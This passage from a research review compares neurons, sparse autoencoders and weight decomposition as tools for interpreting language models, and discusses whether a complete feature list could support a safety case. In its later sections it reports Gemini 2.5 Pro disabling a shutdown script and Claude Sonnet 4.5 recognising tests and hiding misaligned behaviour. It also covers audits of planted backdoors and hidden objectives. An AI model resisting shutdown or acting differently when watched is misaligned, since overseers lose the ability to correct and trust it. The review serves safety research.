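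With this method, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, about as many units as the SAE circuits needed. The SAEs, from the public Llama Scope collection, had eight latents for every dimension of the residual stream, or about 32,800 per layer. That is more than twice the number of neurons in a layer, but the SAE circuits were no smaller. The evaluation also allowed the SAE's error into the circuit as a unit of its own, although no reader can interpret it. The researchers found similar results without matched pairs of sentences, and tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the conclusion.

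Verb agreement is a simple and regular behaviour, so 200 is not an estimate for behaviours like deception. But Arora and colleagues also repeated a task from Lindsey and colleagues' work with transcoders, in which the model names the capital of the state containing a given city. Small groups of neurons represented separate steps, such as getting from the city to the state, and changing their activations changed the answer.

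### Goodfire's case for clean neurons

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire made the broadest claim for neurons in October 2026, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata had helped produce some of that evidence, including a 2019 circuit in the image model InceptionV1 in which information about cars seemed to be stored in unrelated dog neurons. On a second look, no later neuron recovered that information from them, and Cammarata knows of no published circuit in which one does.

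Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. After some architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons in small versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, whereas under the superposition hypothesis a network short of neurons should pack unrelated things together.

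For language models, the evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main function and another 7% have two related ones. Nobody yet understands the remaining 2% to 4%. A 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

The number of neurons that have one job depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and treats it as growth from a single core, but someone who saw only the final triggers might well call them unrelated. The number also depends on whether weak activations are included. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so a stricter cut-off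 gives it a simpler description. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages change with such choices, and calls the whole argument a working hypothesis.

The essay is also directly relevant to SAEs. According to a summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), Cammarata found that SAEs mostly produced copies of existing neurons. If so, many latents match real parts of the model, but training an SAE was an inefficient way to find them. Not all latents can be copies, since Bricken and colleagues found no neuron equivalent to their latent for Arabic script, at least in their very small model.

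### Pruning and describing neurons

Cammarata's colleagues published more systematic tests in November, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its neurons into groups called experts and uses a router to choose a few experts for each token. In each layer, the chosen experts have 4,096 neurons in total. When the researchers kept only the 320 strongest activations on each token (7.8%) and set the rest to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

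This change in loss is small, but it could correspond to a large difference in training compute. If loss fell with training compute C as C^(−0.05), the illustrative rate used earlier for GPT-4, a loss 2.9% higher would correspond to about 44% less compute. The test shows that most expert activations matter little on ordinary text, but some weak activations could still matter a lot on rare inputs.

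Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output. They grouped the results into "modes", or distinct computational roles. Most neurons had a single mode or one dominant mode. This is a better test than looking at triggers alone, because two odd-looking triggers may serve the same computation.

Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A judge model used the descriptions in two tests:

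- It predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- It predicted the neuron's activation token by token where the neuron fired strongly. Putting these predictions in place of a switched-off neuron repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.

The descriptions also helped to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

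The test behind the 95% figure is relatively easy to pass, because random text rarely resembles what a neuron responds to. A description as loose as "computer code" could pass it for a neuron that responds only to one kind of error message. The 73% figure is stronger evidence because it requires predictions good enough for the model to use, though it covers only strong activations.

Neither figure alone shows that neurons are special, because a random direction through a layer's activations also has high and low values that an agent could try to describe. For this reason, Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their analysis of circuits. The useful quantity is the gap between neurons and random directions, as with random dictionaries for SAEs.

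### Detection, steering and auditing

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on practical tasks where SAEs had performed poorly. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons without labelled examples, using the passages that most activated each neuron, automatic descriptions of it, and readouts of its output.

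The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is consistent with the earlier result that a trained probe is the better detector when labels are available. Steering by adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream worked about as well as trained methods. SAE latents did much worse than several trained methods in AxBench, but the two studies used different tests, so they don't show directly that neurons steer better than latents.

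Neurons have a clearer advantage when a model changes. Further training alters a neuron's weights but leaves it in the same place, so an auditor who has the original model can compare each neuron before and after. An SAE trained on the original model may fit the altered one badly, and a newly trained SAE has its latents in a different order. Shone and Dunlap compared neurons this way in models with planted backdoors and other hidden behaviours, and found that neurons helped an auditor discover what the training had added. In *AuditBench*, where SAEs gave little benefit, the agent investigated each altered model without comparing its neurons to the original's.

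They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about hacking. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and looking at neurons helped them see how the methods hid it.

### Larger models use more neurons

Goodfire's pruning result comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same idea to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense models, which run all their neurons on every token. The researchers allowed each model's loss to rise by at most 2.9% and measured how many neurons it had to keep.

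In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed on each token still rose about 20-fold:

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
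| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

For someone who wants to read what a model is doing, the number of neurons matters more than their share of the total. The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so 286,000 neurons is about 4,600 per layer on every token, while many SAEs use fewer than 100 latents. SAE reconstructions can harm a model's predictions far more than a 2.9% rise in loss, so the comparison is uneven, but neurons are still clearly a much longer description of a typical token. This doesn't contradict Arora and colleagues, whose 200 neurons accounted for one narrow choice between two verb forms.

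The 7.8% figure also excludes the shared expert in Goodfire's model, which runs on every token alongside the experts that the router chooses. Goodfire left this shared expert untouched. Counting its neurons raises the share kept under Goodfire's rule to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same loss.

The router may make expert neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends only legal text to one expert, a neuron there can look like a neuron for "contract" because it never runs on other text. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the researchers grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so the sorting of tokens explained much of the apparent selectivity. They had not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice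 of expert depends much less on what the token is.

### How far the sceptics disagree

Outside researchers have mostly objected to the conclusions that people drew from Cammarata's essay. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives three reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Nanda disputed the claim, which sounds like a stronger objection.

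Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because describing a neuron is much easier than explaining what thousands of neurons compute together. Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that it remains an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

Another objection concerns the text used in the tests. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that safety work needs explanations that hold up in unfamiliar situations, and suggests testing neuron descriptions on jailbreaks, gibberish, rare tokens that make models behave strangely, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. The post also proposes checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. SAEs and natural language autoencoders failed a test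 of that kind in Karvonen and colleagues' study, and neuron descriptions could fail it too.

The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it. These commercial stakes make independent evidence more valuable. Some comes from Arora and colleagues, who published before the essay, and from Shone and Dunlap, who worked at a different company. Their results support the more modest claim that neurons are useful units of analysis. They don't test the estimate that 90% of neuron poles have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to check with a labelling study.

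### What neurons leave out

Many of the SAEs in earlier sections describe the residual stream, which has no neurons. Neurons write to it, but so do the attention layers. At any layer, the residual stream is the exact sum

$$x = \text{token embedding} + \sum \text{attention outputs} + \sum_i h_i\,w_i$$

where the last sum covers every neuron in the earlier layers. Halfway through Llama 3.1 8B, it has 16 × 14,336, or about 229,000, terms. An SAE tries to describe the same vector with perhaps a hundred latents. Its description is approximate, but a person might read it. The attention outputs have no neurons of their own, so a list of neurons leaves that part of the sum unexplained.

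The fairest comparison is therefore between neurons and SAEs or transcoders trained on the same block of neurons, and there the 2026 results favour neurons fairly strongly. For the residual stream, the comparison depends on whether the model uses concepts that exist only as combinations of neurons and attention outputs. The linear probe that detected harmful intent almost perfectly in Gemma 2 9B read a direction in the residual stream, and many neurons and attention outputs could contribute to that direction without any one of them representing harmful intent. Someone who wanted a single unit for harmful intent would then have to find the right combination, either with labelled examples or by training something like an SAE.

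## What a complete list of features would require

Reading through a list of a model's features can rule out a danger only if the list is complete, whether its entries are neurons or SAE latents. Elhage and colleagues hoped for such a list in 2022. For SAEs, the argument from the list to a safe model has five premises:

1. The model's activations are sums of features from a definite set.
2. Training an SAE recovers those features.
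3. The dictionary includes the rare features as well as the common ones.
4. The model computes with these features.
5. Someone has described each of them correctly.

If all five are true, a danger that is missing from the list is also missing from the model. There is evidence for and against every premise:

| Premise | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Definite set | Many latents reappear in wider dictionaries and in separate training runs | Which latents appear also depends on the width, the sparsity and the random seed |
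| Recovery | In one artificial test, a TopK SAE found 99.9% of the known features | Three other types of SAE found almost none of them on the same data |
| Rare features | Wider dictionaries have latents for rarer concepts | Claude 3 Sonnet knew concepts for which its largest dictionary had no latent |
| Computation | Removing a latent for Arabic script made a small model worse at predicting Arabic | With an SAE in one layer, GPT-4 predicts text only as well as a model with a tenth of its training compute |
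| Description | Language models can often predict from a description where a latent fires | The description of a latent that detected places in Italy mentioned only researchers and authors |

Peng and colleagues offer the best theoretical support for a definite set of features. Their recovery principle assumes that activations have an exact sparse structure, with at most K features active at once, and that these features occur in varied combinations. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary can reconstruct every activation exactly using fewer than K features at a time, and that a dictionary with fewer entries must sometimes use at least 2K. They acknowledge that readers could see such a strong conclusion as a reason to doubt the assumption of sparse structure. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions that assumption directly.

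Even a well-known latent can have a misleading name. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that researchers name latents after the passages that activate them most strongly. The "Golden Gate Bridge" latent usually fires on text unrelated to the bridge.

### Coverage of rare concepts

Templeton and colleagues tested coverage by looking for latents for concepts that Claude 3 Sonnet had clearly learned. They gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Sonnet described what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. A description of mid-20th-century physicists was too broad, but one that added "especially Richard Feynman" was barely specific enough to count.

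Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. But in their largest dictionary, the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. That dictionary had 34 million latents, about 12 million of them alive.

They then looked at chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 single-word names in each category. Names common in the training data almost always had a latent, and rare ones usually did not. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below 1/n, where n is the number of alive latents. For the largest dictionary, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion alive latents.

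Templeton and colleagues tentatively suggest that the rule may come from Zipf's law, by which the nth most common item is about 1/n as common as the first. If a dictionary of n latents covers the n most common concepts, the rarest of them has a frequency proportional to 1/n. This would also fit the recovery principle. Real dictionaries don't follow the ranking exactly, because they use some extra latents for splitting. One latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Wider dictionaries also added new concepts, such as a group of latents for earthquakes that had no counterpart in the smallest.

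The SAEs' training data closely resembled Sonnet's own, so the experiment can't show which of the two matters. If the SAEs' data matters, researchers could improve coverage of rare concepts by adding text about them, but only for concepts they had already thought of.

A missing latent also doesn't prove that the dictionary has lost the information. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could represent by combining a latent for large non-capital cities with one for places in New York state.

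### A feature active once in 100 million tokens

Suppose a model has a feature that is active on one token in 100 million, perhaps for a phrase that triggers a hidden behaviour. Several of the SAEs in earlier sections had 500 million training tokens. On average, such a run contains the feature

$$5\times10^{8}\times10^{-8} = 5$$

times. The chance that it never appears is only e^(−5), or about 0.7%, so the SAE will almost certainly encounter it. But five examples have very little influence on training. If a latent for this feature lowered the squared error by 1 each time, it would save 5 in total. A latent that refined some common feature, active on one token in 10,000, would fire 50,000 times. Even if it lowered the error by only 0.01 each time, it would save 500. Training therefore favours the second latent, however important the rare feature is for safety.

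By the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary needs about 100 million alive latents for a 50% chance of including the rare feature. If 65% of all latents were dead, as in Sonnet's largest dictionary, it would need about 290 million in total.

The SAE would also need more data. If it needs a fixed number of examples of a feature to learn it, the data required grows in proportion to the number of features, as Templeton and colleagues point out. If it needs 1,000 examples, learning a feature that appears once every 100 million tokens would take 100 billion tokens. The compute for training an SAE grows with its width times the amount of data, so reaching features ten times as rare would take about 100 times as much compute.

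Some dangerous features may be much more common. In the online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a 2026 paper on decomposing a model's weights, a commenter guessed that circuits for a deceptive character might be active on one token in 10,000 in ordinary text. Those circuits would be active much more often if they later drove real deception. An SAE could find features that common, but an auditor would still need to know that no rarer features mattered.

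### Why a safety case needs a complete list

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A complete list of a model's features could support one by elimination. If no feature on the list represented a secret objective, we could conclude that the model had none. A partial list doesn't support that conclusion, because the objective could be among the missing features.

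Finding nothing on a partial list is still some evidence. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that an SAE would reveal 60% of such objectives. If the auditor finds nothing and there are no false alarms, the chance falls to

$$\frac{0.1\times0.4}{0.1\times0.4+0.9}\approx 4.3\%$$

If the SAE revealed 99% of hidden objectives, the chance would fall to about 0.1%. The auditor can't tell which figure applies without knowing how well the dictionary covers hidden objectives. Researchers could measure coverage of London boroughs because a complete list of boroughs existed, but there is no complete list of the objectives a model might hide.

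Even a complete dictionary might have no single feature that represents a danger. If a model can represent New York City by combining two broader features, it might represent a harmful plan by combining features that look harmless. Elhage and colleagues planned to study how features interact, and that study would therefore have to be complete too.

In the comments on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), one reader argues that no method can achieve such completeness. Answering even one question about a model with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer. The reader concludes that a person would have to take in every detail of the model, which no one can do.

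A partial list of features can still reveal dangers, because finding one doesn't depend on what else is on the list. If a latent suggests that a model is pursuing a hidden objective, researchers can test this with experiments on the model. Anthropic's auditing agents found a planted objective with the help of an SAE that nobody claimed was complete.

### Whether scaling or better objectives could complete the list

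Peng and colleagues expect larger SAEs to recover more of a model's features, and Templeton and colleagues thought larger SAEs might extract the missing ones. Others, such as Bussmann and colleagues, put more hope in better training objectives.

There is good reason to expect further progress from scaling, because larger SAEs capture concepts that smaller ones leave in the reconstruction error. But Engels and colleagues found that part of the error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries widened, at least in middle layers. Better training objectives can correct distortions that researchers know how to measure, such as the absorption of first-letter features. With either approach, researchers still have no way to tell when a dictionary is complete.

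Leo Gao of OpenAI, who led the work on GPT-4's SAE, still hopes to understand neural networks fully, but now favours training new models whose circuits are simple from the start. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* describes this approach. In a 2022 study, explaining one simple behaviour took more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. In the new models, about half a dozen channels and neurons can explain behaviours of similar complexity. But these models are separate from the ones people use, and the method can't itself scale to leading models. Gao hopes first for an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018.

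Gao also concedes that every existing interpretability technique scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise. Researchers therefore use weaker tests, and Gao sees this as a reason to value rigour more rather than to give up.

Other researchers, including Paulo and Belrose, treat a dictionary only as a useful description. On this view, an incomplete dictionary is not a failure, but nobody can use it to argue that a danger is absent.

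### DeepMind's turn to pragmatic interpretability

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up the goal of complete understanding in late 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's new approach, which is built around proxy tasks. These are measurable tasks on current models that stand in for a larger safety goal. One example is the auditing game with a planted objective. The team recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probes or reading the model's written reasoning, and developing complicated ones only when those fail.

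The change came partly from the team's experience with SAEs. The team had spent much of 2024 improving reconstruction at a given sparsity without knowing what a lower but still nonzero error would mean. It says it learned far more from practical tests, such as its probing experiments, though it still values SAEs for discovering things nobody was looking for.

The DeepMind team's main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not produce a better one. The DeepMind team notes that subtracting such a direction could cause the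 misaligned behaviour if the direction also contains concepts related to misalignment, though it doubts that this happened here.

In another case, the team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They didn't need an SAE or any access to the model's internals.

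These cases show that incomplete knowledge can explain a particular behaviour or improve a test. They don't provide the guarantee that a complete list was supposed to support, and Neel Nanda, who leads the team, doesn't expect interpretability to provide that guarantee. In a 2025 interview, *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he said the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out".

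Critics object to the change for several reasons:

- *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* asks what would replace guarantees, such as being sure that an AI reports its beliefs honestly.
- *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that if researchers must always beat methods that ignore a model's internals, the work that survives will be whatever scores well and not whatever produces understanding.
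- Gao argues that a fix nobody understands may stop working without warning as models change.
- In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader doubts that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be useful for. Another replies that most progress in the world comes from small improvements.

The DeepMind team accepts some of this criticism. It says that part of the field should continue curiosity-driven research and that ambitious reverse-engineering should remain one bet among several. The critics are right that pragmatic work can't substitute for a guarantee, but this doesn't make a guarantee more achievable. Researchers can at least measure progress on proxy tasks, whereas nobody can measure how close a dictionary is to completeness.

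### Decomposing the weights

SAEs describe a model's activations, and Goodfire argues that such methods treat each layer's weights as a black box. Parameter decomposition tries to describe the computation directly by splitting the weights into simple parts.

Each part, called a subcomponent, reads one direction v from its input and writes another direction u. A weight matrix is the sum of its subcomponents:

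$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Suppose one subcomponent has v = (1, 0) and u = (0, 2), and another has v = (0, 1) and u = (1, 0). On the input (3, 1), the first reads 3 and writes (0, 6), and the second reads 1 and writes (1, 0). These sum to (1, 6), the full matrix's output. On the input (3, 0), the second subcomponent reads 0, so removing it doesn't change the output.

A matrix can be split in infinitely many ways, so the method needs a rule for choosing one. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) looked for subcomponents that could be removed in random combinations when an input didn't need them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) made the test harder with a method called VPD, which trains a second network to predict which subcomponents matter on each token. An adversary then searches for the combination of supposedly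 unimportant subcomponents whose full or partial removal does the most damage. Training makes the model's output withstand these attacks while using as few subcomponents as possible.

This rule should prevent feature splitting. Suppose VPD replaced one general mechanism with ten narrow ones and marked only one as important on each input. The adversary could leave the other nine on, which would make the output too large.

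The rule also matters for claims about the whole model. If one set of subcomponents explains the output on one input and a second set explains it on another, the two sets together should still give the right output on both. Researchers could then combine explanations of single inputs into a general account of the model's behaviour.

The number of mechanisms also has a limit. According to an argument in a discussion of *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, superposition can give a model more features than dimensions but not more circuits than weights. This makes the list finite in principle, though the limit is of little practical help for a model with billions of weights.

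Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, decomposing the 28 million that are not part of the token embeddings. They found about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which an average of 205 mattered on each token. They measured how well the model predicted text with different subcomponents switched on:

| Subcomponents switched on | Loss | Share of pretraining needed to reach the same loss |
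|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important ones, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Important ones only | 2.94 | 11.8% |

The last figure is close to the 10% for GPT-4 with an SAE in one layer, although VPD replaced every layer. The comparison is only rough because the models differ so much in size and training.

VPD also passed a test for feature splitting. When the researchers increased the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders used almost all the latents they had. One would expect a stable count if the model had a definite set of mechanisms. But the count included only subcomponents that were active at least once in a million tokens, so it leaves out any mechanism that the model uses once in 100 million.

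The decomposition is much less reliable against a determined adversary. After the adversary searched for 20 steps, removing supposedly unimportant subcomponents changed the model's predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83. After 320 steps, the divergence was 40.2, which means the predictions were completely different. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think perfect robustness is desirable, because an adversary can add up tiny accidental effects that never matter in practice. They also don't know how much robustness is enough to combine explanations safely. Their graphs show which subcomponents influence one another but not how they compute the result, so they call their explanations incomplete.

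In their post announcing the paper, the researchers wrote that the approach is "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about". The first independent results on larger models are less encouraging. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, compared VPD with their own method, ASPD, on one weight matrix from each of three models. A language model saw four passages on which a subcomponent was active and one that belonged to another subcomponent, and had to find the odd one out. Guessing gives 0.20:

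| Model | ASPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.57 | 0.22 |

Cao and colleagues trained the VPD versions themselves, so better settings might improve the scores. In Qwen3 8B, they also removed the subcomponents most strongly linked to a chosen feature. With ASPD, the effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they removed random subcomponents, while with VPD it was no more concentrated than expected by chance.

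ASPD works on larger models partly because it is trained to reproduce each matrix's output instead of the whole model's. But it brings back some of the problems of SAEs. It uses a BatchTopK encoder to decide when each subcomponent is active, with a width and sparsity that the researchers choose in advance. It also drops VPD's requirement that the output be preserved when any combination of unneeded parts is removed, because adding that requirement had mixed or negative effects. In VPD, the requirement protected against feature splitting and was the reason to expect that explanations of single inputs would add up to an account of the whole model.
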